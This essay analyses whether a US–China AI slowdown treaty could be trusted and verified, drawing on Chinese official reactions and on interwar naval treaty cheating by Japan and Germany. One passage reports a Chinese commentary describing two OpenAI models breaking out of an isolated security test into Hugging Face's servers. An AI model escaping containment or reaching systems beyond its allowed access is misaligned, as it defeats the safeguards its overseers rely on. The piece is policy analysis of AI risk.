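If China planned to trap the United States in a treaty, it should welcome American calls to slow down. Instead, Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that in September 2026 China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and sees the calls to slow down as an attempt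 to hold China back.

This is only weak evidence against the trap theory, because Amodei was not offering a treaty. In the same essay, he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Xiang Ligang, one of three researchers the state-run *Global Times* interviewed for its response, accurately said that Amodei accepted the need for eventual cooperation with China while openly trying to widen the American lead. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

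Even a fair mutual pause would disadvantage China, because if both countries stopped on the same day, the United States would keep its lead. Chinese leaders who suspect that a slowdown would lock in that lead could refuse to sign, or could sign and then feel little obligation to a deal they thought unequal. A cap set above China's present level would weaken this objection.

Beijing's attitude to the danger is harder to judge. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Chinese leaders worry more immediately about people using AI to tear society apart than about AI acting on its own. Yet the newspaper's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the loss-of-control risks that Anthropic's researchers describe.

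*Qiushi* has published material that supports either view. In May, Yu (2026), the head of a state research academy, repeated Xi's position in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* that accelerating AI development is a strategic question for China. In a July commentary, 钟 described an accident at OpenAI in which two models broke out of an isolated security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. 钟 treats loss of control as a real risk and blames the accident partly on the low priority that American policy gives to safety, but rejects halting development.

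A few days before Trump and Xi met in November, the journal carried an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Other readers are more cautious. The Chinese phrase, 智能爆发, can also mean a looser "intelligence burst", which need not involve AI improving itself at runaway speed. Some may read the article as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. jacquesthibs notes that it doesn't call for slowing down.

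The article deserves more weight than a speech to foreign diplomats because it appeared in the journal the Party uses to tell officials at home what they may think and say about theory and policy. However, it bears on whether China's leaders fear AI, not on whether they are honest, since either an honest or a dishonest leadership could have approved it. Leaders who believed that a runaway AI could kill everyone would have less reason to attempt a breakout, but one article does not show that China's leaders believe this.

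The people who would build a secret system seem less worried. jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, interviewed for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), said that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on alignment and security. A government advised by these laboratories might underestimate the danger of a secret project, especially since a pause could leave it with no American safety work on newer systems to borrow.

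Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries is real, but doubted that superintelligence would give China the "decisive strategic advantage" that American officials talk about. In Sheehan's account, Xi sees AI mainly as a way to improve many industries, from manufacturing to scientific research. If that is right, Chinese leaders have less to gain from a breakout than most American models assume. But their view of the potential gains could change quickly. They care about AI more than any other technology, and Thompson mentions a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder appears committed to building artificial general intelligence.

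### Would Beijing have reason to trust Washington?

Dodge and Hochberg assume that American institutions would force the United States to keep its word. Secrets are harder to keep in a country with a free press, independent courts and engineers who change employers every few years. But a court can't enforce a treaty against a classified programme it has never heard of, and a president can leave a treaty. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan to recognise Beijing, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed. In 2018 President Trump abandoned the nuclear agreement with Iran while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to it.

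Openly withdrawing from an agreement is not cheating, but it can be just as bad for a country that has already given something up. A Chinese adviser asked whether to sign an AI pause would surely bring up the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal.

Chinese readers can also follow the American debate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said, in Sheehan's paraphrase, that it will all be over if America loses AI to China. Dodge and Hochberg's plan to cut China off and race ahead is also public. A Chinese official who took such statements as evidence of intentions would conclude that the United States believes the winner takes everything, and so has every reason to carry on in secret. American hawks draw the same inference about China from evidence of about the same quality.

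This kind of distrust can lead a state to cheat even if it entered the agreement in good faith. If Beijing put the chance of American compliance at 50%, below the two-thirds needed to make complying worthwhile in the previous section's assurance game, it would cheat even though it preferred a mutual pause. Whether China means to cheat would therefore depend partly on what Washington did to reassure it.

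### A government that cannot make its own side comply

A breach might also happen against the wishes of the leaders who signed the agreement. Beijing sets national policy, but provincial and city officials carry out much of it, and their careers depend heavily on growth and investment. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off monitors to protect their factories. The problem eased when Beijing bypassed the local governments and sent its own inspection teams. An AI company that brings a province prestige, jobs and a large data centre could expect similar protection.

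The same two provinces were involved in an actual treaty violation. The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, had required China to stop making the chemical CFC-11 by 2010. Using air samples taken in South Korea and Japan, Matthew Rigby and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2019 that emissions from eastern China had risen after 2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei, and accounted for at least 40–60% of an unexpected global increase. Small factories had kept using the chemical to make insulating foam because it was cheap. Beijing cracked down, and by 2019 the emissions had fallen back. Publicity would probably have worked less well if the production had been state policy.

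China's ban on Bitcoin mining is a closer comparison to AI, since miners also fill buildings with power-hungry computers. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of global mining fell from 44% in May 2021 to practically nothing in July, after the government ordered miners to stop, but was back at 22% by September. The Centre thought that many miners had kept operating and disguised their location. But Bitcoin miners can scatter small numbers of machines wherever there is spare electricity, while training a frontier model usually takes many thousands of closely connected chips.

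The US government also has trouble with American companies. Dodge and Hochberg cite reports that, after OpenAI had nominally closed access from China, customers there used its models through Microsoft's cloud service to train AI models for sale.

A discovered breach is weaker evidence that a government means to cheat if its companies could have acted without its approval. Suppose a dishonest government would produce a detectable violation 80% of the time, and an honest government with weak control over its companies would do so 50% of the time. An adviser who started at even odds should be only about 62% sure that the government was cheating. The government's reaction would be stronger evidence. Leaders who wanted the agreement to work would close the site and let the other side confirm the closure, whereas leaders who had ordered the project would stall, or close one building and move the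 chips to another.

The difference also affects which terms are worth asking for. An honest but weak government might welcome foreign technical help, central inspectors and rewards for informants, because they would strengthen its control over its own provinces. China already has a precedent for accepting outside inspection, having allowed international inspectors into some of its civil nuclear facilities. A government that planned to cheat would resist these measures, so its response to them is further evidence of its intentions. An illegal system is just as dangerous to the honest party whoever authorised it, though a company hiding from both Beijing and Washington would find it harder to assemble the chips.

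## What Japan gained by exceeding the naval treaty limits

A government that deliberately cheats may still gain little from it. In the 1920s and 1930s, Japan's navy secretly exceeded limits that Tokyo had freely accepted, and no inspectors checked its ships. Historians now know roughly what the ships weighed and how they performed in battle, so this is one of the few cases where we can estimate what a country gained from a hidden breach.

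### What the treaties limited

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 halted a race among the victors of the First World War to build capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster battlecruisers. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The resulting 5:5:3 ratio among the three largest navies also applied to aircraft carriers. The treaty stopped nearly all construction of capital ships for ten years. It limited each capital ship to 35,000 tons, and most other warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Because it did not limit the number of these smaller ships, the navies began competing to build cruisers of the maximum size.

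The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller ships for Britain, the United States and Japan. Japan could have 12 heavy cruisers, which carried 8-inch guns, while the United States could have 18. Japan could also have 70% of the American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers, and as many submarines as the United States. The treaty extended the halt on building capital ships to the end of 1936.

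Japanese admirals had wanted 70% in capital ships too, the minimum they thought necessary to defeat an American fleet in their own waters. When the navy's chief delegate at Washington asked whether to accept less, the navy replied that it would, because Japan "cannot compete with the United States numerically" (Costlow, 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*).

The treaties measured ships by standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea with crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or spare water for the boilers. A foreign officer can count a cruiser's guns and estimate its length from a photograph, but needs much better information to calculate its weight. Governments therefore relied on each other's reports, and Japanese naval files in the Japan Center for Asian Historical Records hold an American notice of May 1933 with details of a new destroyer. The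 U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of interwar agreements, found no sign that the negotiators of the naval treaties had considered inspection. They relied on good faith and on naval attachés, officers posted to embassies abroad.

### How far over the limits the ships were

The declared figures below are those Japan gave the other powers. The actual figure for the Myoko class comes from Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, and the other actual figures are the ones naval reference books commonly give. The books differ by a few hundred tons because historians have to calculate the figures from the ships' weights on trial.

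| Ships | Completed | Declared tons | Actual tons | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myoko class (4 cruisers) | 1928–29 | 10,000 | about 11,250 | 13% |
| Takao class (4 cruisers) | 1932 | 9,850 | about 11,350 | 15% |
| Mogami class (4 cruisers) | 1935–37 | 8,500 | about 11,000 | 29% |
| Ryujo (carrier) | 1933 | 7,100 | about 7,900 | 11% |

Together, these 13 ships weighed about 22,000 tons more than Japan declared, or as much as two extra cruisers. That is roughly 3% of the 763,000 tons the treaties allowed Japan in all categories. Among heavy cruisers alone, however, the hidden weight of the Myoko and Takao classes raised Japan's tonnage from 60% of the full American allowance to about 66%, most of the way to the ratio its admirals had wanted.

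Japan planned only part of the excess. While the Myoko class was under construction, the Naval General Staff added larger torpedo mounts and more living space, which it expected to weigh 500 tons. The original design was already at the treaty limit, so the staff knew it was breaking the treaty. But the first ship finished, the Nachi, was almost 1,000 tons heavier than the revised plan. About a third of the excess was therefore deliberate and the rest was bad estimating, although Japan concealed all of it. Japan misstated the Mogami class's weight from the design stage, declaring 8,500 tons for a design of 9,500, and the finished ships were heavier still.

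Japan had used up its allowance of heavy cruisers, so it gave each Mogami-class ship fifteen 6.1-inch guns, which made them light cruisers, and designed them to take 8-inch guns later. It began swapping the guns in 1939, when the treaties no longer bound it, and this raised its number of heavy cruisers from 12 to 16. Preparing for the swap went against the purpose of the London treaty, but it did more for Japan's strength on paper than the false weights did, and an inspector checking the ships' weight could not have objected to it.

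Japan designed the carrier Ryujo at about 8,000 tons because the Washington treaty did not count carriers of under 10,000 tons. The London treaty closed that loophole while the ship was under construction, and from then on the false figure for its weight understated how much of the carrier allowance Japan had used.

Italy did much the same. It tried to keep its first 10,000-ton cruisers, the Trento class, close to the limit, but by the end of the 1920s it was building the Zara class well above 11,000 tons. It declared its Littorio battleships of the mid-1930s as 35,000 tons, but they exceeded 40,000. France openly began more new battleship tonnage than the treaty allowed. When Britain objected, France pointed to the naval agreement Britain had just made with Germany.

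The democracies also stretched the rules. The American carriers Lexington and Saratoga were each 3,000 tons over their 33,000-ton limit, which the US Navy justified with a clause about adding defences to existing ships. British designers filled part of the Nelson class's anti-torpedo protection with water that was excluded from the ships' weight because it was classed as a reserve for the boilers. A Hoover Institution essay, which names Japan and Italy among the offenders, says that "the history of arms control agreements is the history of violations". That is fair as a count of violations, but it treats a cruiser 13% over its limit as the same kind of event as a secret nuclear weapons programme. Someone deciding whether to sign a treaty needs to know how large the violations are likely to be.

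### What the extra weight bought and what it cost

Japan's heavy cruisers were faster than American ones, had a longer range and carried more guns, according to the naval historian Sadao Asada, whom Costlow quotes. Some of that superiority came from the weight above the treaty limit. But Jon Hoffman, a Marine major who taught history at the US Naval Academy, argued in 1991 that the overweight cruisers did not affect the outcome of any battle. He attributed Japan's early victories around Guadalcanal to better tactics, training and weapons, which he thought had nothing to do with ship size.

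The last part of this goes too far, because torpedo mounts were among the things that made the Myoko class overweight. In the Battle of the Java Sea in February 1942, two cruisers of that class sank two Allied cruisers with torpedoes. But Japanese destroyers carried the same torpedoes, and they won a battle off Guadalcanal that November without any cruisers. Japan had also rebuilt its heavy cruisers between the end of the treaties and the war, making them heavier still. It could have added much of the illegal weight then without breaking any promise. Cheating mostly gave Japan stronger cruisers a few years earlier, when it was not fighting another naval power.

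The problems appeared sooner. On 12 March 1934 the torpedo boat Tomozuru capsized in a storm less than three weeks after the navy received it, and 100 of its crew died. The London treaty exempted warships of under 600 tons, so designers put a destroyer's weapons on a hull about half the size, which made it top-heavy. The navy then checked the stability of its other ships and found problems in the Ryujo, the Mogami class and several classes of destroyer. It had planned 20 torpedo boats of the Tomozuru's class but built only four.

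In September 1935 a typhoon caught the Fourth Fleet on manoeuvres and tore the bows off two destroyers. The authorities strictly concealed the facts, according to Japan's Failure Knowledge Database, a collection of engineering accident case studies. The Mogami class already had cracks in its welded hulls from firing its guns. Workers strengthened the ships and added bulges to their sides to steady them, which slowed them by about two knots. The Ryujo spent most of the summer of 1934 in the dockyard and went back for nearly eight months after the typhoon. By then it weighed about 10,400 tons, almost 50% more than Japan had declared.

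These failures came from trying to fit too many weapons into ships that still had to look legal. Cheating does not fully explain them, since the Tomozuru was within the rules, and a navy that ignored the limits entirely could have built bigger and steadier ships. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), an essay on a blog about warships, argues in defence of the treaties that an American captain would rather meet a supposedly 10,000-ton cruiser that really weighed 12,000 tons than a 20,000-ton cruiser with 10-inch guns. The treaties could not stop the cheating, but the need to hide it limited how far ships could exceed the rules.

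### What British and American intelligence knew

The British suspected that Japan was exceeding the limits. In 1935, when intelligence officers told the Royal Navy's chief ship designer the declared tonnage of the Mogami class, he replied that the Japanese "must be building their ships out of cardboard or lying", because the guns, speed and armour did not fit that figure. This was not proof, and Britain does not seem to have used it to confront Tokyo. The next year the Italian cruiser Gorizia had to use a British dry dock at Gibraltar, where the British could work out that it was overweight, and nothing came of that either.

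The other navies did not need to know the Mogami class's true weight to respond to it, because they could see its guns. *The Naval Race*, a newspaper article of November 1933, warned that Australia's heavy cruisers could neither outrun the Mogami nor survive its fire. According to *Empire's Navy*, Britain was planning 9,000-ton cruisers with twelve 6-inch guns by January 1935, and *Jane's Fighting Ships*, the standard naval yearbook, regarded them as a response to the Mogami class and a similar American design.

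*Blinded by the Rising Sun?* (Pyke, 2016) finds that American intelligence assessments of Japan between the wars were highly accurate about its industry and strategic position but flawed about its technology and tactics. An outsider judging a secret AI project might similarly estimate its chips and electricity fairly well but misjudge the quality of its models.

The lack of inspection also produced a false alarm. American officers believed that Japan was secretly fortifying the Pacific islands it governed under a League of Nations mandate, which the Washington treaty forbade. A study by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reported that Japanese records did not support this belief, and that the suspicion had helped convince Americans that Japan would not honour any treaty. More than thirty years after Japan launched its overweight cruisers, the same study still concluded that the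 signatories appeared to have honoured the naval treaties.

### What Japan gained by leaving openly

On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and both that treaty and the 1930 London treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan laid the keel of the battleship Yamato in November 1937. The Yamato and its sister ship, the Musashi, each had a standard displacement of about 63,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, the largest on any warship. Hoffman points out that construction of the two ships, which writers often cite as an example of cheating, began only after the treaties had ended. American Heritage makes the same point but adds that Japan had violated their spirit by drawing up the plans while the treaties were in force.

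Each of these battleships was about 28,000 tons over the old limit, more than the hidden excess of all 13 ships in the table combined. They were a poor investment, since American aircraft sank both. Japan gained more from carriers. The Shokaku and Zuikaku, which it began after the treaties lapsed, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. So did the Soryu and Hiryu, whose breaches are harder to dismiss as trivial. Japan began them in 1934 and 1936, while the limits still applied, and finished them afterwards. It had room in its allowance for two ships of about 10,000 tons each, but these grew to about 16,000 and 17,000. The notice period gave the other powers two years' warning, but it also let Japan start work on a fleet that would no longer be illegal by the time it was ready.

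Withdrawal also ended the exchange of information. *Naval Intentions* reports that in June 1937 Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, told the House of Commons that Britain therefore had no official knowledge of Japan's battleship plans. Other sources partly filled the gap. Twenty-one months before work on the Yamato began, The Northern Advocate's *World's Biggest Warship for Japan* (1936) carried a report, traced to a European attaché in Tokyo, that Japan planned to build a giant battleship. *Secret Building*, a report from the same week, said British officials doubted that Japan could afford one. The Americans also received false information. The Harvard Crimson's *Japan Builds New Fleet* (April 1938) carried an agency report that the US Navy had learned of Japanese "super-cruisers", which Japan never built.

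But Japan's open departure from the treaties provoked a response that its secret cheating had not. In February 1938 the United States, Britain and France asked Tokyo to disclose what it was building. *Strong Cruisers*, a press report of the time, called the British note virtually an ultimatum, because Britain threatened to exceed the limits of its own newer treaty if Japan stayed silent. Japan did not give the assurances the three governments wanted, and they raised their battleship limit to 45,000 tons. Hoffman writes that by 1939 the United States had more warships under construction than Japan did.

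### Did the treaties handicap the honest navies?

Costlow thinks the treaties contributed to the Pacific war by weakening American and British deterrence. Congress was reluctant to pay for new ships that the next treaty might require the navy to scrap, and the Admiralty thought it unwise to request more carriers while politicians hoped for further cuts. The two countries rearmed late and slowly. In a September 1941 document that Costlow cites, the Japanese government warned that American naval power would surpass Japan's after the following autumn. That gave Japan a reason to attack while it still had a chance. Costlow is an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, where Dodge also works. His argument is the best historical support for her fear that a treaty restrains only the side that takes it seriously.

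Hoffman replies that Congress did not want a larger navy anyway. Between 1923 and 1932 it authorised one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines, fewer than the treaties allowed. In 1936 the US Navy was still more than 50,000 tons below its carrier limit, so that limit was not holding it back. Japan, by contrast, built close to its limits wherever it could, and completed no new battleship for 15 years. By 1927 it had built or was building 214,000 tons of modern cruisers, which were not yet limited, against 155,000 for the United States. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency likewise suggested that, because the United States was reluctant to build, the gap might have been much wider without the treaties.

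The dispute depends on what Congress would have done without a treaty. Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, evidently expected the Americans to build, since he told colleagues that keeping the stronger powers "tied down" to the ratio was to Japan's advantage. But Costlow argues elsewhere in the essay that the treaty mostly confirmed cuts governments had already decided on. If so, it can't also have been the main reason for the small American fleet. His claim about expectations is more plausible, because hope for the next treaty could discourage spending even when the current one allowed it. Nobody has a good way to separate the effects of that hope from those of the Depression and the public's dislike of armaments.

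Even if Costlow is right, secret cheating did little of the damage. The United States fell behind because it built less than the treaties allowed and then reacted slowly to Japan's publicly announced withdrawal. Inspectors in Japanese shipyards could not have directly corrected either mistake, though proof in 1929 that the Myoko class was overweight might have made Congress less trusting.

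## What Germany gained by evading its naval limits

Germany evaded two sets of naval limits between the wars, and it had freely accepted only the second. The Treaty of Versailles, imposed by the victors of the First World War in 1919, limited its navy to 15,000 men, six old battleships, six light cruisers and some smaller ships. It banned submarines and capped new battleships at 10,000 tons. Hitler renounced these restrictions in March 1935. On 18 June he agreed with Britain to limit the German fleet to 35% of the size of the British one. Britain accepted Germany's right to an equal submarine force, but Germany promised to keep its force to 45% of Britain's. Another agreement in July 1937 limited battleships to 35,000 tons and required each country to send the other details of any large ship four months before starting work on it.

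The 1935 bargain required little of Germany, because its shipyards would have needed many years to reach 35% in any case, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study. Hitler told his delegates to discuss nothing else until Britain accepted the ratio. The Admiralty was willing to accept it because it wanted reliable information about what Germany was building.

### Submarines abroad and money off the books

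The navy kept its submarine designers working by moving them abroad. In 1922 three German shipyards set up a design firm in the Netherlands, and the navy put money into it in 1925, according to RealClearHistory's *Here's How U-Boats, Crews Were Prepped for Action* (2022). Turkey ordered two submarines from the firm. The German military historian Walter Scherff lists the later stages in the *Annotated table of contents of a history of the German navy*. They include a submarine built in Spain, a 250-ton model built in Finland, crews trained in both countries, and a submarine school that opened in Germany in 1932 disguised as a school for anti-submarine warfare.

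At first the navy did much of this without telling the government. Captain Lohmann ran the secret funds and put some of the money into a film company, which led journalists to expose the scheme in August 1927. The defence minister resigned. But Scherff's outline shows that the navy closed only the projects it could not defend and continued the others. From 1928 the government tacitly approved the work, but parliament still did not know about it.

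Gordon's *Long-Term Deception* (2018), an article on German air rearmament in the CIA's journal, describes how officials hid money for secret programmes by padding the budget estimates for items such as parts and labour. Schuessler's *Extracts from a book on the German navy's operations* (1937), a secret history that the navy printed for itself, reports that after Hitler took power, the navy's secret budget grew, partly through credits meant for creating jobs, and the body that had checked secret spending lost that role.

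### False weights

The navy also lied about the size of its ships. On 13 November 1935 the German naval attaché in London told the Admiralty that the battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau would displace 26,000 tons (Warshipsresearch, *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau*, 2025). An internal navy table of February 1938 lists their true displacement as 31,300 tons (Harvard Nuremberg Trials Project, *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships*). The table became evidence at the postwar trial of Erich Raeder, who commanded the navy from 1928 to 1943.

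A ship's weight can be estimated from its length, width and draught, which is how deep it sits in the water. Foreign observers could check length and width from photographs, and Germany reported them correctly, at 226 and 30 metres. It hid the extra weight by understating the draught by about a metre. For the planned successors to the Bismarck, which would have displaced 56,200 tons, officials worked out three possible false weights between 43,000 and 46,850 tons, each with a matching draught. They did not want to announce a larger figure than Britain, the Soviet Union or Japan was about to publish, in case Germany was blamed for an arms race.

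| Ships | Completed | Declared tons | Actual tons | Excess | Source of actual figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutschland class (3 armoured ships) | 1933–36 | 10,000 | 10,600 to 12,340 | 6–23% | Erich Gröner, historian of German warships |
| Scharnhorst class (2 battleships) | 1938–39 | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20% | Nuremberg Trials Project |
| Admiral Hipper class (3 heavy cruisers) | 1939–40 | 10,000 | about 14,000 | about 40% | Naval reference books |
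| Bismarck class (2 battleships) | 1940–41 | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% | Nuremberg Trials Project |

Some books put the Admiral Hipper class at nearly 16,000 tons, but that figure includes part of the fuel, which the treaties did not count.

Together these ten ships weighed about 40,000 tons more than Germany declared, nearly twice Japan's hidden excess. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study wrongly says the evidence did not corroborate the charge that German battleships were overweight. When Raeder's lawyer asked him at Nuremberg whether he disputed the violation, he answered "No, in no way" (Battleship Bismarck Website, *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials*).

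Raeder claimed that Germany never exceeded its total tonnage before the war, and for battleships the figures support this. The 35% ratio allowed Germany 183,750 tons of battleships. The true weight of the four new ones was 146,000 tons and that of the three Deutschlands about 34,000, a total of about 180,000. The Scharnhorsts were also well under the 35,000-ton limit for a single ship, so Germany could have declared their true weight and built the same ships. The Bismarcks exceeded that limit, and the Admiral Hippers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit for a heavy cruiser. The five Hippers that Germany planned would have totaled about 70,000 tons, against an allowance of 50,000, but it finished only three.

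Raeder blamed the extra weight on added protection against sinking and on designers who had not built a large warship for many years. He said the greater draught was a nuisance because Germany's river mouths are shallow. He had an obvious motive to make the breach sound defensive and accidental. When the prosecutor asked why Germany had not told Britain that the ships had come out 20% heavier, Raeder said he could not explain it.

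### How much time the secret work saved

The submarine work probably gained Germany more than the false weights did. Germany commissioned its first new submarine, U-1, on 29 June 1935, eleven days after signing the agreement with Britain. The yard at Kiel had laid the keel of the second, U-2, on 11 February, while Versailles still applied, and the navy commissioned it less than six months later, on 25 July. A newspaper report that April, Papers Past's *German Submarines*, had said Germany could build 250-ton boats in five months.

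Germany could build U-2 so quickly because it had already tested the design. The prototype, built in Finland and later called the Vesikko, had the same displacement and almost the same length. A Finnish yard received the order in October 1930 and launched the boat in May 1933, 31 months later. If Germany had started from nothing in March 1935 and taken just as long, its first submarine would have appeared in the autumn of 1937. That suggests the earlier work saved a little over two years. The actual saving may well be smaller, because the Finnish boat was an experiment built without urgency, and Germany still had its designs from the First World War.

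The navy thought the secret work had been essential. At Nuremberg, the prosecution read out the preface to Schuessler's history, which called the work "the primary condition for a later rearmament" (reproduced on the French history site PHDN). But the preface also promised more recognition for the little-known men who had done the work, so the book was unlikely to play down their efforts.

Germany made little use of its head start in submarines. It commissioned 35 in 1935 and 1936, but only one in 1937 and nine in 1938. When war began in September 1939 it had 57, and only 26 of them were suitable for the open ocean. It built more than a thousand during the war. The navy did benefit from the secret preparation, which gave it experienced designers, a working torpedo programme and crews who had trained for four years. But the number of submarines in 1939 depended much more on what Germany chose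 to build after 1935, when it no longer had to hide the work.

The surface fleet was small too. In September 1939 Germany had two modern battleships, the three Deutschlands, one heavy cruiser, six light cruisers and about 20 destroyers. Britain had 15 battleships and battlecruisers and about 180 destroyers. The Bismarck, the Tirpitz and Germany's only aircraft carrier, the Graf Zeppelin, were unfinished. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Neither Navy Was Ready* (1981) notes that some historians blame the navy's quarrels with the air force for the failure to complete the carrier. Even at their true weights, the five largest German ships in service totaled about 97,000 tons, little more than half of what the 1935 agreement allowed.

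Shortages of money, steel and shipyard capacity therefore limited Germany more than the agreement did. According to the Nuremberg judgment on PHDN, Raeder wrote in 1940 that Hitler had hoped to postpone the conflict with Britain until 1944–45, by which time the navy would have been far stronger. On the day Britain declared war, Raeder wrote that his surface ships could do little more than show that they knew how to die bravely.

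### What Britain and France knew

The Treaty of Versailles, unlike the naval treaties Japan signed, provided for inspectors. Allied officers carried out more than 800 inspections in six weeks in the autumn of 1924, according to Gordon. The German army had a liaison office that obstructed them, and factories often had advance notice of visits. The inspectors could not follow German pilots to a secret training base in the Soviet Union. Even so, they concluded in their final report that Germany had never intended to disarm and had done everything it could to frustrate them. The British and French governments ignored the report, and the inspectors left in January 1927.

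The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency judged that the inspectors and military attachés had measured Germany's violations "with remarkable accuracy". The difficulty was enforcement. Inspectors who found a violation could only complain to the German government, then to a conference of Allied ambassadors, which could ask the Allied governments to act. The treaty's penalty was occupation of German territory, which Britain in particular thought was out of proportion to most of the offences, so the Allies increasingly did nothing. A smaller penalty might have been more useful because the Allies might have been willing to impose it.

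Other governments could see much of Germany's naval rearmament without inspectors. Germany openly debated the first Deutschland-class ship in its 1928 election. The ship worried other navies because of its 28 cm guns and long range, neither of which the treaty prohibited. The few hundred tons by which it exceeded the treaty's weight limit made little difference. Germany offered to stop work on it in return for admission to the Washington naval treaty with an allowance of 125,000 tons of large warships, but France refused to revise Versailles. France then built two fast battleships, the Dunkerque and the Strasbourg, and Germany enlarged its next pair of ships in response. In June 1934 Hitler approved plans for ships of 18,000 to 19,000 tons, almost double the legal limit, and told Raeder to keep the figure secret.

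On 27 April, the Evening Post's *German Submarines* (1935) carried a London report that Germany had ordered several submarines, in "a further breach" of Versailles. Seven weeks later, without consulting France, Britain signed an agreement that made them legal. This may have been sensible, since Britain was not going to fight over a dozen coastal submarines, and some limit was better than none. But it showed Hitler that he might get a better treaty by openly breaking the one he had.

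On weights, however, Britain often believed what it was told. The quotation in the title of Maiolo's *'I Believe the Hun is Cheating'* (1996), an article on the Admiralty's technical intelligence, suggests that somebody there had doubts. Yet British planners took the Bismarck's shallow reported draught as a sign that Germany meant to use it in the Baltic. The blog Weapons and Warfare argues that the British preferred not to look closely, because proof of cheating would have embarrassed a government trying to appease Hitler and might have obliged it to pay for larger ships. That is plausible, but the blog is not a strong source on what officials were thinking. Raeder said at Nuremberg that any naval expert who saw the Scharnhorst would have realised it was nothing like a 10,000-ton ship, but it is much harder to tell 26,000 tons from 31,300 by eye.

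Poor information can also make the honest party too fearful. Gordon finds that Britain underestimated the German air force for years and then, within months, began to overestimate it. After 1935 Germany staged fly-pasts with fighters that had no working weapons and transport planes painted to look like bombers. By the Munich conference of 1938, British and French leaders believed that Germany was too strong in the air to confront. Hitler gained more from that exaggeration than from much of what his predecessors had hidden. A government that cheated on an AI agreement might also benefit from hinting that it had a stronger system than it did.

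### Does the German case support Dodge and Hochberg?

Dodge and Hochberg cite Versailles as an example of a dictatorship evading limits that democracies obey. But the treaty limited only Germany's forces, so it can't show that an agreement handicaps the side that complies. If Britain and France armed too slowly against Hitler, the reasons were their budgets, their voters, their memories of the last war and, in Britain's case, perhaps partly the separate naval treaties.

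Dodge and Hochberg also acknowledge that the Allies knew about the violations and lacked the political will to punish them. Germany's case therefore gives weaker support to their argument that nobody could verify an AI treaty, because verification worked fairly well and still did not help. They could reply that a treaty democracies will not enforce is useless however good the inspectors are. That is a serious objection to an AI agreement, but answering it would require penalties that governments would actually use rather than more inspectors.

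Versailles was also unlike any treaty proposed for AI, because the victors imposed it. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency found that countries broke imposed treaties far more often than those they had negotiated. The agency overestimated compliance with the negotiated treaties, because it missed the false ship weights that both Japan and Germany reported. Still, nearly every German party regarded Versailles as an injustice, and a Chinese government that had negotiated its own terms would have less reason to feel that way.

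The 1935 agreement suits Dodge and Hochberg's argument better, although they don't mention it. Germany proposed the ratio, promised to exchange accurate information and gave false figures within five months. Britain kept its new battleships close to 35,000 tons and armed them with 14-inch guns. In May 1941 the Bismarck, armed with 15-inch guns and nearly 7,000 tons heavier than declared, sank the old battlecruiser Hood and damaged the Prince of Wales, one of Britain's new battleships. British ships and aircraft sank the Bismarck three days later, on its first operation. The extra weight made it harder to sink, but its guns were no secret, and by the time it was finished Britain and Germany had agreed to raise the limit to 45,000 tons.

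### Japan and Germany compared

| | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tonnage | About 22,000 tons in 13 ships | About 40,000 tons in ten ships, over half of it in ships unfinished when war began |
| Main gain | Stronger cruisers a few years early | Up to about two years saved on the first submarines |
| Main cost | Unstable ships, repeated repairs and lost speed | Deeper draught, and greater French distrust |
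| What rivals knew | They suspected the weights and could see the guns | They knew of many Versailles breaches but often believed the later weights |
| Response | None to the weights, but new cruisers to match the guns | Little to the Versailles breaches, and then an agreement that legalised submarines |

Before 1933, the violations convinced French officials that the Germans were treacherous, and French intelligence exaggerated what it found. As a result, France refused to relax the treaty for German governments that were much less dangerous than Hitler's.

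Ships in both countries had to look legal, which limited how much extra weight they could carry. Submarine design had no such limit, because a few dozen engineers in a Dutch office did not look like naval rearmament. An AI pause could have the same weakness. A government might find it hard to hide a huge data centre but easy to keep a small research group working on better training methods for use once the pause ended. Germany still needed shipyards, steel and several years to turn its designs into a navy, and it did that work openly.

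## The Soviet biological weapons programme under a treaty without inspections

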